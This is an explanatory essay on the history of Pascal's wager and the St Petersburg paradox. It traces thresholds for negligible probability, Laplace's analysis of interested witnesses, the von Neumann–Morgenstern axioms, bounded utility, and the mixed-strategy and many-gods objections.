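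He tried to work out what chance such a person ignores. Someone who thinks he cannot win 20 coins must regard prizes of 32 coins and above as impossible. Together these have a probability of 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32, which he is treating as zero. But the 16-coin prize also has a probability of 1/32. The game is worth 2 coins if he ignores that prize too and 2.5 if he doesn't, and Nicolaus Bernoulli gave each answer at different times. He conceded that nobody could say exactly when a probability is small enough to ignore. Cramer thought this favoured his own solution, because he could ask himself how much money he would ever want but had no way to find out at what point a chance becomes nothing.

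The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert revived the proposal in 1761. In *Reflections on the Calculus of Probabilities*, he considers a colleague's reply that no one could pay the larger prizes. Even if the owner of the game had the absurdly large fortune of 2⁹⁹ écus, he could pay for at most 100 tosses, so the game would be worth only 50 écus. D'Alembert answers that nobody would pay 50 écus either. To win it back, the player would need the first heads to come on the seventh toss or later. D'Alembert puts the odds against this at 127 to 1, but he counts only the seventh toss itself, and the correct odds are 63 to 1. Few people would take the bet even with the odds corrected. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson noticed another weakness in the colleague's reply in 2012. If the player gives any positive probability to the owner's being able to pay without limit, the expected value is infinite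 again.

D'Alembert concludes that people should treat a very small probability as zero. He imagines a player who wins 2¹⁰⁰ écus if heads comes up for the first time on the hundredth toss, and nothing otherwise. The expected value is 1 écu, but d'Alembert thinks that anyone who pays that much to play is throwing it away. He also says that nobody would risk an écu on one ticket out of 128 for a prize of 128 écus without regarding it as lost. He was too confident about what people want, since plenty of people bought lottery tickets at far worse odds, as Arnauld and Nicole had complained a century earlier.

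D'Alembert saw the difficulty with a threshold more clearly than anyone before him. If a probability of 1/1000 counts as zero, he argued, it would be strange for 1/999 to keep its full value. But if we reduce 1/999 a little, we need a rule for how much to reduce it and a reason not to reduce 1/4 and 1/3 as well. He thought these questions showed that the ordinary rule was faulty. They are also a problem for his own replacement, because they don't arise under the ordinary rule, which never reduces a probability.

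His view also depends on a mistake about coins. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses has the same tiny probability as 100 heads in a row, so someone who treats chances of that size as zero must expect no sequence to occur, although one certainly will. D'Alembert escaped this result by denying that the sequences are equally probable. He believed that mixed sequences were more natural than long runs, and that tails became more likely after several heads. He had made a related error in an *Encyclopédie* article, which *Jean Le Rond d'Alembert on Probability and Statistics* dates to 1754, when he gave the chance of getting heads within two tosses as two thirds. The game has only three possible outcomes if it stops at the first heads, but heads on the first toss is twice as likely as either of the others, so the chance is three quarters.

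### Buffon's one in ten thousand

In 1777 the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed treating any chance of 1/10,000 or less as negligible. In the translation by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010), *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, he starts from the fear of death, which he thinks affects people more than any other fear. His mortality tables put the odds that a man of 56 will survive the next 24 hours at 10,189 to 1, and a healthy man of that age doesn't worry about dying today. Buffon infers that chances this small should neither trouble anyone nor give anyone hope. If a man kept buying one ticket a day in a lottery with ten thousand blanks and a single prize, Buffon would offer him an even bet that he would die before he won.

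Buffon sent the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who liked it but thought the threshold should be nearer 1/100,000. He pointed out that the mortality tables include people who are already ill, and that these people do fear death. Buffon replied that the difference hardly affected his conclusions.

By Buffon's figure, the chance that the first heads in the St Petersburg game comes on the 13th toss, 1/8,192, is just large enough to count, but the chance for the 14th, 1/16,384, is too small. Only 13 rows of the table remain, each worth half a coin, so the expected value is 6.5 coins and the largest prize is 4,096. Hey and colleagues also report that Buffon had a child play the game 2,048 times, with an average prize of a little under 5 écus. This is close to what one would expect, since in 2,048 games about half end on the first toss, a quarter on the second and so on, which gives an average of about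 5.5. But the typical average rises by half an écu each time the number of games doubles, so the child's result doesn't show that the game has a finite value.

The figure of 6.5 depends on treating each large prize as a separate outcome. The chance that the game lasts 14 tosses or more is 1/8,192, which is above Buffon's threshold. If the player groups these results into one outcome, "8,192 coins or more", he can't ignore it, and the value of the same game rises by at least one coin.

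Buffon's comparison with death has a similar problem. A daily risk of 1 in 10,190 amounts to about 3.5 per cent over a year, and a man who ignored it every morning would never make a will. Buffon discusses a case in which a friend leaves a large sum with us and we make a note of it the same day. He says we do this to reassure the friend, not because we fear dying overnight. That may be how it feels, but the note would hardly reassure anyone if there were no risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the game adds that Buffon's argument moves from what men of his age do to what everyone ought to do. It also needs the premise that these men's everyday reactions to risk are reasonable.

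Buffon's threshold of 1/10,000 doesn't affect a wager made at even odds. Pascal's summary gives the unbeliever a chance of one half, and the infinite prize depends on that one chance rather than on a long series of ever smaller ones. The threshold also doesn't affect someone who thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that God exists. Only a person who puts the probability below 1/10,000 can use the threshold to treat it as zero and escape the wager. Cramer's ceiling has more effect, because it makes the prize finite for everyone. But by Pascal's own arithmetic, a bet of one life at even odds is still worth taking if the ceiling is higher than two lives.

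### Voltaire's protest and Diderot's imam

Other critics objected less to the sums than to the kind of offer Pascal was making. Writing about the *Pensées* in 1734, Voltaire called the wager "a bit indecent and childish" and thought talk of winnings and losses did not suit such a grave subject. He added that his interest in believing something was no proof that it existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Franklin replies that Pascal was recommending an action, not offering a proof, and that a choice nobody can avoid deserves careful calculation. People use mortality tables to decide how much life insurance to buy, and few would now call that indecent. Voltaire gives a reason to dislike the wager but doesn't identify a fault in its reasoning.

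Denis Diderot's remark that an imam could reason just as well as Pascal is more damaging. Writers often date it to 1746, when Diderot anonymously published *Pensées philosophiques* in response to Pascal (Musées de Langres, "Pensées philosophiques"), but it comes from the 1770 *Addition* to that book. The remark is an early version of the many-gods objection, that the wager's reasoning supports rival gods equally well. Franklin appeals to what Pascal's worldly readers took seriously, but Paul Saka has replied that those readers knew about Islam, Judaism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily imagine other religions.

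In *Thoughts on Religion*, an English version of the *Addition*, Diderot also asks why the miracles of Jesus should be true and those of Muhammad or the Greek healer Aesculapius false. He observes that childhood education keeps a Muslim from baptism and a Christian from circumcision. If upbringing decides which god seems probable, a reader in Constantinople could work through Pascal's table and arrive at a different religion with equal confidence.

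Diderot then applies infinite stakes to a case that has nothing to do with choosing a religion. Suppose a father believes that most people go to hell and that a child who dies at birth goes to heaven. By killing his newborn child, he would guarantee it eternal happiness, so Diderot concludes, with heavy irony, that the act deserves infinite praise. He asks Charles-Marie de La Condamine, who campaigned for smallpox inoculation, why a father may inoculate his son to protect him from a disease but may not kill him to protect him from hell. A believer can answer that God forbids murder and that the father would risk his own soul. But the calculation then compares two infinite stakes, and the child's life on earth still counts for nothing.

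### Laplace's interested witness

Diderot left the imam and Pascal with equally good arguments. Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French astronomer and mathematician, tried to show that both arguments are bad because of the size of what they promise. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace (1814) discusses the wager in his chapter on testimony, using a geometrical form that he attributes to the mathematician John Craig. Witnesses say God has told them that anyone who follows certain instructions will enjoy an infinite number of happy lives. By Pascal's arithmetic, any finite chance that they are right is reason enough to obey.

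Laplace first objects that, on this reasoning, we should do what the witnesses prescribe precisely because they exaggerate their promises beyond all limits, a consequence he calls "repugnant to good sense". This objection could be used against the expected-value rule, but Laplace keeps the rule and argues that the exaggeration itself lowers the probability that the witnesses are telling the truth.

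Suppose an urn contains the numbers from 1 to 1,000. Someone draws one number, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that it was 79. Either 79 was drawn and the report is true, or another number was drawn and the report is false.

- The number was 79 and the witness told the truth. The probability is 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000.
- The number was something else and the witness lied. If he picks his lie at random from the 999 wrong numbers, the probability that he says 79 is 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999 = 1/10,000.

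A true report of 79 is nine times as likely as a false one, so the probability that 79 was drawn is 9/10. Drawing 79 was improbable beforehand, but that gives us no reason to distrust the witness, because a lying witness was equally unlikely to name 79.

If the witness has a bet on 79, he may well choose that number when he lies, and Laplace tries a probability of 1/9 for this. The probability that another number was drawn and he falsely reports 79 is then 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/9 = 111/10,000, and the chance that he is telling the truth falls from 90 per cent to 9/120, or 7.5 per cent. Laplace says that common sense already makes us suspicious of a witness with something to gain, but that we can use the calculation to work out how suspicious to be.

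If the witness gains by naming the highest number in the urn and names it whenever he lies, his announcement of that number is less likely to be true. The probability that he announces it falsely is now 999/1,000 × 1/10 = 999/10,000, so the probability that the announcement is true is 9/(9 + 999) = 9/1,008, or about 0.0089. Laplace gets the same figure for a witness who reports a white ball from an urn with 999 black balls and one white one, since anyone who lies about a black ball can only say "white".

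The general formula is short. Let t be the probability that the witness tells the truth, n the number of numbers in the urn, and q the probability that he names the highest number if he lies. When he announces the highest number, the probability that he is right is

P = t / (t + (1 − t) × q × (n − 1))

With t = 0.9 and q = 1, this simplifies to 9/(n + 8). The table shows that probability multiplied by n, which would be the expected number of happy lives if n were the number on offer.

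| Highest number, n | Probability that the witness is right | Probability × n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.083 | 8.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.0089 | 8.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000009 | 9.00 |

Promising more lives therefore gains the witness almost nothing after the first hundred or so. The prize grows, but his credibility shrinks at nearly the same rate, so their product never reaches 9. For the wager, Laplace uses a milder assumption, that a liar names the highest number only half the time, and the product then approaches 18. For infinitely many lives, he says, the probability becomes infinitely small and the infinity disappears from the product, "which destroys the argument of Pascal".

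This is a slight overstatement. Pascal's bettor stakes one life, and an expected gain of nearly nine lives is still worth that stake. If liars always name the highest number, the promise is worth less than one life only when the witness lies more often than he tells the truth. Laplace has removed the infinite expected gain from the argument, so the bettor must now consider the reliability of the witness and the sacrifices that a religious life requires, both of which he could ignore under Pascal's table.

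The result depends on the assumption that liars' preference for the largest promise does not weaken as the promise grows. If a liar picks a number at random, as in the first example, the witness is right with probability 0.9 however large n is, and the product grows without limit. Laplace's assumption is reasonable for someone whose income or following depends on impressing people. But a clever fraud might make a smaller, more believable offer if his listeners have learned to distrust extravagant ones, and an extravagant offer would then be less likely to come from him.

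Laplace also assumes that every number in the urn is equally likely, so that the highest has a probability of only 1/n before the witness speaks. A Christian could reply that God's generosity is not a lottery, and that we should expect an infinite reward if God exists. Suppose the Christian gives the reward a prior probability of 1/100, whatever its size. After hearing from a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten and promises the reward whenever he lies, the Christian should give it a probability of 9/(9 + 99), or 1/12. This probability does not fall as the prize grows, so an infinite prize would still outweigh everything else. Modern writers on finite versions of the wager have proposed a "leverage penalty", which builds something like Laplace's 1/n into the prior probability.

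Drawing numbers of happy lives from an urn is also odd. If the witness lies in promising n lives, the number drawn is lower, but it averages about half of n, which would still be a splendid reward. Laplace counts only the promised number, which makes sense if people who follow a false witness get nothing.

Pascal's defenders might answer that Christianity does not rely on a single witness. Laplace shows that agreement can be very strong evidence. If two witnesses, truthful nine and seven times in ten, independently say that number 2 came out of an urn of 100, and neither has any reason to prefer that number, the chance that they are right is 2,079/2,080. But if both gain by naming the highest number, their lies will agree without any arrangement, and the chance that they are right when they name it is only 0.175. A large number of independent witnesses could still overcome this, provided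 that each was more often truthful than not and that they had not learned the story from one another.

Laplace discussed Pascal in a chapter on testimony partly because Pascal had defended a reported miracle in his own family. In 1656 Pascal's niece, who had suffered for three and a half years from an abscess near her eye, recovered after touching it with a relic believed to be a thorn from Christ's crown. Doctors declared that neither nature nor their remedies had cured her, and crowds came to Port-Royal. Laplace found it painful to read Pascal's arguments that this miracle was necessary to religion. He thought that even great minds accept improbable stories when everyone around them does. On his account, an extraordinary claim needs more evidence than an ordinary one, and Pascal had not asked for it in his niece's case or, later, in the wager.

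### A letter from the Mahdi

The American philosopher William James returned to Diderot's point in "The Will to Believe" (1896). He imagined a letter from a man claiming to be the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect. The man promises infinite happiness to anyone who accepts him, and asks his readers to weigh that gain if he is genuine against their finite sacrifice if he isn't. James observed that this argument follows Pascal's logic but would have no effect on his own audience.

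William James said that Pascal's argument left Protestants unmoved because the hypothesis was dead for them, meaning that they felt no inclination to believe it. He thought the argument could be the last push for someone already half drawn to Catholicism. He also doubted that a faith adopted after such a calculation would be worth much, and suspected that God might enjoy denying these believers their reward. That would change the payoff table, because not everyone who wagers would receive the prize. Pascal would answer that the calculation only gets a person to Mass, and that real faith comes later.

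A dead hypothesis can still be possible. A member of James's audience might have put the chance that the letter was genuine at one in a billion, and with an infinite prize the expected-utility rule would still require him to obey. He could defend his refusal with Laplace's argument, since a false Mahdi has every reason to promise as much as he can. But James describes people who would throw the letter away without considering its probability. Their refusal is weak evidence against the rule, because they have not done the calculation it requires.

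## The axioms of expected utility, 1944 to 1970

Pascal and Daniel Bernoulli had both weighted prizes by their probabilities, but neither had explained why someone facing a single choice should go by the average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern offered an explanation in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They began with a person's preferences between gambles and set out a few axioms, or conditions those preferences should meet. Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. Decision theorists call a result of this kind a representation theorem.

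### Two ways to find the halfway point

Bernoulli thought of utility as the amount of good that a sum of money does its owner. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, explains how a person could measure this without considering any gambles. The person finds an amount between 0 and 100 dollars that they would prefer to nothing exactly as strongly as they would prefer 100 dollars to it. If that amount is 40 dollars, then the utility of 40 dollars is halfway between the utilities of 0 and 100 dollars.

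By the early twentieth century, many economists had lost interest in such comparisons. Vilfredo Pareto and others held that utility only represented the order of a person's preferences. But an order is not enough to calculate an expected utility, as the umbrella example showed, so on this view Bernoulli's rule had no quantities to average.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern recovered the numbers by asking about gambles instead of strength of preference. The person who chose 40 dollars might be equally happy with 30 dollars for certain and an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. On their scale, 30 dollars is therefore the halfway point. In general, if B is exactly as good as an even gamble between A and C, then

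u(B) = ½u(A) + ½u(C)

The two scales can lead to different choices. Suppose we offer this person 35 dollars for certain in place of the even gamble. On Bernoulli's scale 35 dollars is less than halfway up, so his rule favours the gamble. On the new scale it is more than halfway up, so that scale favours taking the 35 dollars. The new scale matches what the person wants to do because it comes from their preferences between gambles. Fishburn says economists took about a decade to sort out the difference, and several wished von Neumann and Morgenstern had used a word other than "utility".

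Pascal described salvation as an infinity of infinitely happy lives. That description shows how good he thought salvation was, but not its utility in the new sense, which depends on what risks a person would take to get it.

### Four conditions on preference

Below, A ≻ B means the person prefers A to B, A ~ B means the two are equally good, and A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B. The gamble pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C can themselves be gambles.

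- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then B ~ pA + (1 − p)C for some p between 0 and 1.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for any C and any p above 0.

This list is tidier than von Neumann and Morgenstern's original, which was hard to follow, partly because they treated equally good gambles as a single object without saying so. Fishburn uses a 1967 version by Niels Erik Jensen. Jensen's continuity axiom requires only that some gamble between A and C be better than B and another be worse. Together with the other axioms, this implies that some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

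Completeness is a demanding axiom because it requires people to rank even options they have never compared, such as a career in law and one in music. The usual argument for independence is easier to accept. Suppose two gambles each begin with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, you get C in either gamble. If it lands tails, you get A in the first gamble and B in the second. Your choice of gamble matters only if the coin lands tails, so your preference should depend only on A and B. However, the French economist Maurice Allais found in the early 1950s that people's considered choices often violate the axiom.

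Fishburn is less enthusiastic about continuity, which he calls "a concession to our system of real numbers". Without continuity, nothing guarantees that real numbers can represent a person's preferences. He still thinks the axiom has some common sense behind it. If A is better than B, a gamble that is almost certain to give you A should usually be better than B too.

### How the theorem works

The theorem uses the same kind of scale as the example of the three holidays, with a utility of 1 for 100 dollars and 0 for nothing. Continuity means that every prize in between is as good as some chance of 100 dollars. Independence means that there is only one such chance, because a higher chance of the better prize is always an improvement. That chance is the prize's utility. Suppose it is 0.5 for 30 dollars, 0.7 for 45 dollars and 0.8 for 60 dollars.

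Now consider an even gamble between 30 and 60 dollars. By independence, we can replace the 30 dollars with a 0.5 chance of 100 dollars, and the 60 dollars with a 0.8 chance, without making the gamble any better or worse. The new gamble has only two possible results, 100 dollars or nothing, and the chance of 100 dollars is

(0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.65

This is also the expected utility of the original gamble. Since 45 dollars for certain is as good to the person as a 0.7 chance of 100 dollars, they must prefer the certain 45 dollars to the gamble, even though the gamble's expected value is also 45 dollars. The same replacement works for any gamble with finitely many prizes, so ranking such gambles by expected utility matches the person's preferences.

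The same scale extends to larger prizes. If someone finds 100 dollars as good as a chance q of a larger prize and otherwise nothing, the larger prize has a utility of 1/q for them. For example, if they find 100 dollars as good as a 0.4 chance of 500 dollars and otherwise nothing, 500 dollars has a utility of 2.5.

Bernoulli had assumed that people should average utilities, while von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the averaging from the axioms. Their argument depends on the axioms being sound, but it doesn't require a long run of similar bets, so it applies to a choice that someone makes only once, such as Pascal's.

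### Trading in circles

One defence of the axioms is that people who violate them are vulnerable to money pumps. Circular preferences, for example, violate transitivity. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff, a travel agent can charge her a dollar to exchange her Cardiff ticket for one to Amsterdam, another dollar to exchange that for one to Bangkok, and a third to get the Cardiff ticket back.

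A similar trick works against someone who violates independence. Suppose another traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, but prefers Bangkok to Cardiff as the prize for heads in a coin toss that sends him to Amsterdam on tails. He holds a ticket for Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails, and he pays a dollar to change the heads prize to Bangkok. If the coin lands heads, he pays another dollar to change Bangkok back to Cardiff, so he has paid two dollars for the trip his original ticket would have given him. If it lands tails, he goes to Amsterdam as he would have anyway, but a dollar poorer.

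Kosonen (2022) states in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that there are money-pump arguments for all four axioms. One objection is that a traveller who sees what the travel agent is doing can refuse the first trade, and that few people meet such an agent anyway. Defenders of the argument can answer that the lost dollars are only a symptom of the first traveller's problem, which is that whichever ticket she holds, there is another she would rather have. She would still have this problem if no travel agent ever noticed it.

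### Salvation and the dollar

Pascal's bettor prefers salvation to 1 dollar and 1 dollar to nothing. Continuity requires that some chance of salvation be exactly as good to him as the dollar. Hájek and Jackson imagine lowering the chance of salvation with a dial. The bettor prefers the gamble to the dollar at every setting above zero, even one in a trillion, and prefers the dollar at zero. No setting makes the two equally good, so his preferences violate continuity.

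The same problem arises on the utility scale. If the dollar has a utility of 1, salvation should have a utility of 1/q, where q is the chance of salvation that is as good as the dollar. But this bettor prefers any positive chance of salvation to the dollar, and the dollar to no chance at all, so there is no such q. No number on the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, however large, can therefore represent the utility he gives salvation.

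Hájek and Jackson report that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who had his own axioms for expected utility, called the wager "outside the scope" of the theory. Jeff Jordan agrees in *Pascal's wager revisited* (1998), citing an argument by Edward McClennen. One of R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's axioms requires that, if two gambles have the same two prizes, a person prefer the one with the better chance of the better prize. But a 90 per cent chance and a 10 per cent chance of an infinite utility both have infinite expected utility, so a person who follows the expected-utility rule must treat them as equally good, which breaks the axiom.

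Adding infinity to the scale also violates independence. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) describes three coin tosses that all bring infinite utility on heads. On tails, the first brings a utility of 10,000, the second brings nothing and the third brings a loss of 10,000. Anyone would rank them in that order, but each has infinite expected utility, so they are equally good by the expected-utility rule.

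Pascal's bettor could avoid these two problems by ranking his options first by their chance of salvation, and using ordinary expected utility only to break ties. He would then prefer a 90 per cent chance of salvation to a 10 per cent chance, and rank the three coin tosses correctly. These preferences can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but they still violate continuity, since any chance of salvation beats any sum of money.

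This may not make him irrational. The best argument for continuity comes from ordinary life. People say they would never risk their lives for a dollar, but they cross busy streets to save one. This suggests that death is a very large but finite loss to them, but it doesn't show that salvation must be a finite gain. The travellers' trades don't work against Pascal's bettor either. If he pays a dollar for a one in a trillion chance of salvation, he gets a new chance that he values more than the dollar, rather than something he already owned. He would gladly buy another.

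Jordan gives the bettor a better reason to worry. The axioms justify the expected-utility rule, so someone who rejects them needs another reason to follow it, and the long-run argument doesn't help with a single bet. This is a serious objection to Pascal's table, which applies the ordinary rule to an infinite utility. The objection is weaker against someone who gives up only continuity, because he still has the other three axioms. Chen and Rubio have proved a representation theorem with a weaker continuity axiom, using a number system that includes infinite and infinitely small numbers.

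The original wager is therefore a poor counterexample to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. A critic can't refute their axioms with preferences that the axioms exclude. He could argue that the axioms should allow them, but he would then be defending Pascal's bettor, when his objection was that the expected-utility rule leads people to attend Mass.

### Which axioms put a ceiling on utility

Excluding an infinite prize doesn't by itself limit how large a finite prize can be. Someone who always maximises expected dollars gains the same utility from every extra dollar, and still satisfies all four axioms for gambles with finitely many prizes. Hájek and Jackson make the same point about continuity, which rules out infinite utilities but allows an unbounded utility scale.

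The situation changes if the axioms also cover gambles with infinitely many prizes. If utility has no upper limit, we can raise the prizes of the St Petersburg game, as Menger did, until the prize for getting the first heads on toss n has a utility of at least 2ⁿ. For simplicity, let the utilities be exactly 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

We also need a dominance principle: a gamble is at least as good as a given prize if none of its outcomes is worse than that prize. The argument then takes four steps.

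1. The first N prizes each add 1 to the utility of the game, because the nth prize has a utility of 2ⁿ and a probability of 1/2ⁿ. Together they add N.
2. There is a 1/2ᴺ chance that the game continues after N tosses. The smallest prize left then has a utility of 2ᴺ⁺¹, so by dominance the rest of the game has at least that utility.
3. Multiplying that utility by its probability adds at least 2, so the whole game has a utility of at least N + 2.
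4. This is true for every N, so no finite number is large enough to be the utility of the game. But the axioms give every gamble a finite utility, so the scale must have had a ceiling after all.

Like salvation, the game violates continuity, because any chance of playing it would be better than any fixed prize, even though each of its own prizes is finite. By the same argument, a game with ever larger losses shows that the utility scale must have a lower bound.

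Fishburn shows that without the dominance principle, the basic axioms still give the game a finite utility, but it needn't equal the probability-weighted sum of the prizes' utilities. He also shows that the utility scale can be unbounded if the theory doesn't require every infinite combination of gambles to be available. He then adds a truncation axiom, which prevents the extreme prizes of the remaining gambles from making their expected utilities infinite.

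The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms of 1954, which derive probabilities as well as utilities from preferences, require utility to be bounded, as Fishburn showed in 1970. The bound follows because a St Petersburg game is always among the options, and one of the axioms is close to the dominance principle. The game is always available because Savage counts any assignment of outcomes to states of the world as a possible act, and his axioms require a set of states that can be divided into events as improbable as we like.

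| Axioms | Gambles they cover | Must utility be bounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's | Those with finitely many prizes | No |
| The same, with dominance | All infinite combinations of gambles | Yes |
| The same, with dominance and truncation | Some gambles with infinitely many prizes | No |
| Savage's | Every assignment of outcomes to states | Yes |

Kosonen writes that the standard axioms imply bounded utility. Savage's axioms do, but whether von Neumann and Morgenstern's do depends on which gambles the theory covers. Someone who wants unbounded utility can exclude the St Petersburg game, though it seems odd to exclude a gamble that anyone can start playing by tossing a coin.

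Keeping both the game and the unbounded scale leads to another money pump, which Kosonen takes from the philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs. Suppose a person holds a ticket for a game that gives 2ⁿ + 1 happy lives if the first heads comes on toss n. Once the coin has landed, she will have a finite prize, and she would then pay 100 dollars to exchange it for a ticket to a new game that gives only 2ⁿ lives, because she values that game above any finite prize. But before the first toss she can see that the exchange would leave her with a worse game than her current one. She therefore pays 50 dollars to make sure that nobody offers it to her, although she could have kept her ticket without paying anything by refusing every offer.

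### A finite prize

Giving salvation a large but finite utility avoids the conflict with continuity. Hájek and Jackson observe that the wager has only finitely many readers, so one of them must give God's existence the lowest positive probability. By Pascal's arithmetic, a large enough finite utility would make the bet worth taking even for that reader.

Jordan also recommends a finite wager, but he expects it to persuade fewer people. He thinks it could move those who give God's existence an even chance or no definite probability. Among people who think God's existence less likely than not, he expects to persuade the upper third and some of the middle third. The difference depends partly on what readers already want. Hájek and Jackson show that some finite value for salvation would be large enough, but a convinced atheist needn't value it that highly, and may be unable to if his utility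 scale is bounded.

The convinced atheist is the more useful reader for testing the axioms. Suppose he refuses a one in a billion chance of an enormous finite prize. His refusal alone doesn't violate any axiom, since he may value the prize at less than a billion times what he would give up. We need to know more about his preferences to show a conflict.

A man is offered gambles on thirty prizes, each much better than the one before. He would rather have an even chance of the first prize, and otherwise nothing, than keep what he has. He would also rather have an even chance of the second prize than the first for certain, and so on up to the thirtieth. None of these choices involves a small probability. But by independence and transitivity, he must prefer one chance in 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) of the thirtieth prize to keeping what he has. If he accepts all thirty gambles and refuses this last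 one, no utilities can fit his preferences. If he instead refuses the gamble on the tenth prize, this shows only that the tenth is less than twice as good to him as the ninth.

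## Whether an infinite prize can be used in a calculation, 1966 to today

Refusing Pascal's bet is evidence against expected utility only if the rule requires accepting it. Most of Pascal's critics assumed that it does and attacked his premises. Ian Hacking defended the reasoning in 1972, though he thought the assumption of even odds monstrous. Archie (2006), in *Blaise Pascal, 'Pascal's Wager'*, quotes Hacking's verdict on the three arguments he found in Pascal: "Each is valid." An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so a valid argument can still have absurd premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names J. L. Mackie and Nicholas Rescher among the critics who agreed with Hacking that the arguments are valid.

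### A coin, a lottery ticket and a hamburger

The trouble is that half of infinity is still infinity. Suppose a reader lets a fair coin decide whether he will wager for God. His expected utility is

(1/2 × ∞) + (1/2 × something finite) = ∞

which is the same as for wagering outright. He could also buy one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets and wager for God only if it wins:

(1/1,000,000 × ∞) + (999,999/1,000,000 × something finite) = ∞

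Decision theorists call these plans mixed strategies. Antony Duff raised this objection in 1986, and Hájek (2003) developed it in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*. Any action might lead to faith, so the objection doesn't depend on a coin or a ticket. A man who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger might talk to a priest in the queue and come to believe. If he gives that outcome any ordinary positive probability, going out for the hamburger has infinite expected utility too. The same is true of worshipping the devil, because he might still come to believe in God.

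Hájek argues that the man can't give his becoming a believer a probability of zero, because of regularity, the principle that only contradictions should have a probability of zero. Pascal's defenders often use the same principle against atheists who give God's existence a probability of zero, so they can't easily reject it here. Someone might also object that Hájek has added rows to Pascal's two-row table. He replies that decision theorists normally treat mixtures of the listed options as available without listing them. He doesn't think it matters much whether we blame the logic or the table.

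If this argument is right, the man eating the hamburger is already maximising expected utility, and so is everyone else who would rather not go to Mass. Their reluctance doesn't count against the rule, because the rule permits what they are doing. But it also permits the man to set fire to the restaurant, since that might lead to faith too. Hájek concludes that the result is a reductio ad absurdum of either decision theory or the use of this kind of infinity in it.

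Even if a reader thinks there is only one chance in a million that Pascal's table is correct, all his options still tie, because a millionth of infinity is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this "Pascal's Revenge". If he also gives some probability to an infinite punishment, his sums contain ∞ − ∞, which has no value, so he can't use the rule to compare his options. Oppy, in *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, thinks it better to keep infinite utilities out of decision theory, which already has trouble with the St Petersburg game.

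### Tossing again

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, argues that mixed strategies don't weaken the wager if people apply them rationally. If the coin lands tails, the man with the coin is an ordinary unbeliever with the same choice as before. If it was rational to toss the coin the first time, it is rational to toss it again, and to keep going after every tail. The chance of ten tails in a row is 1/1,024, and the chance of tails for ever is zero, so sooner or later he will wager for God.

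Robertson replied in 2012 that some series of gambles need never end that way. Suppose the man first rolls a die with 4 sides, then one with 9, then one with 16 and so on, and wagers for God as soon as he rolls a 1. The chance that he hasn't yet done so is 3/4 after the first roll. After three rolls it is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 = 5/8

As the rolls continue, this figure falls towards 1/2 but never below it. The man can therefore keep rolling for ever and still have an even chance of never wagering.

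Kenny Easwaran and Monton answered that the gambler could finish Robertson's whole series in a minute if each roll took half as long as the one before. He would then face the same choice again. They proved that someone who gambles in this way at uncountably many moments (as many as there are points on a line) will wager for God with probability 1, provided he cannot reverse the wager afterwards. They accept that nobody could physically do this, but they think a person should do now what an idealised version of himself would end up doing.

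An actual unbeliever would hardly resemble this idealised gambler. If he buys one of a million lottery tickets every week for fifty years, he has about one chance in 385 of ever winning. Monton's argument also has to show that after tails he must toss the coin again, not merely that he may. Hájek had pointed out in 2003 that everything the man might do next still has infinite expected utility, so he may stop tossing.

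Hájek and Jackson describe a further argument that Hájek published in 2024. A person who is still thinking about the wager might end up taking it, so thinking about it already has infinite expected utility, and he has no reason to stop. Some philosophers hold that people can't rationally assign probabilities to actions they are still deciding about. If they are right, the expected utility of thinking is undefined. Infinity isn't greater than an undefined quantity, so the rule of maximizing expected utility still doesn't require him to wager.

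### Rival gods

Diderot's imam example produces the same kind of tie between religions. In 1966 James Cargile showed how easily a critic can add gods to the table. For each real number, the critic can imagine a god who would rather contemplate that number than do anything else. Mackie used actual religions instead, writing in 1982 that the church with the key to salvation might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunni Muslims, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. Oppy suggests a god who rewards all and only people whose favourite number is 17. If that god has any ordinary positive probability and offers an infinite prize, adopting 17 as a favourite number has infinite expected utility.

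Defenders of the wager reply that these gods are not equally probable. Jeff Jordan would dismiss the outlandish ones because no tradition supports them. This works against Oppy's god, but several of the religions on Mackie's list have long traditions. William Lycan and George Schlesinger appealed to simplicity in 1989. When several scientific theories fit the evidence equally well, we prefer the simplest. They think an absolutely perfect God is the simplest kind, because perfection implies all the other traditional attributes. If a god had a favourite number, we would still have to explain why he chose it. This is a better reply to Cargile, but it gives no reason to prefer Pascal's Catholicism to Islam or Judaism, which also teach that there is one perfect God.

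Oppy adds that atheists can make this objection without taking the god of 17 seriously, as long as they think the Christian God is not much more probable.

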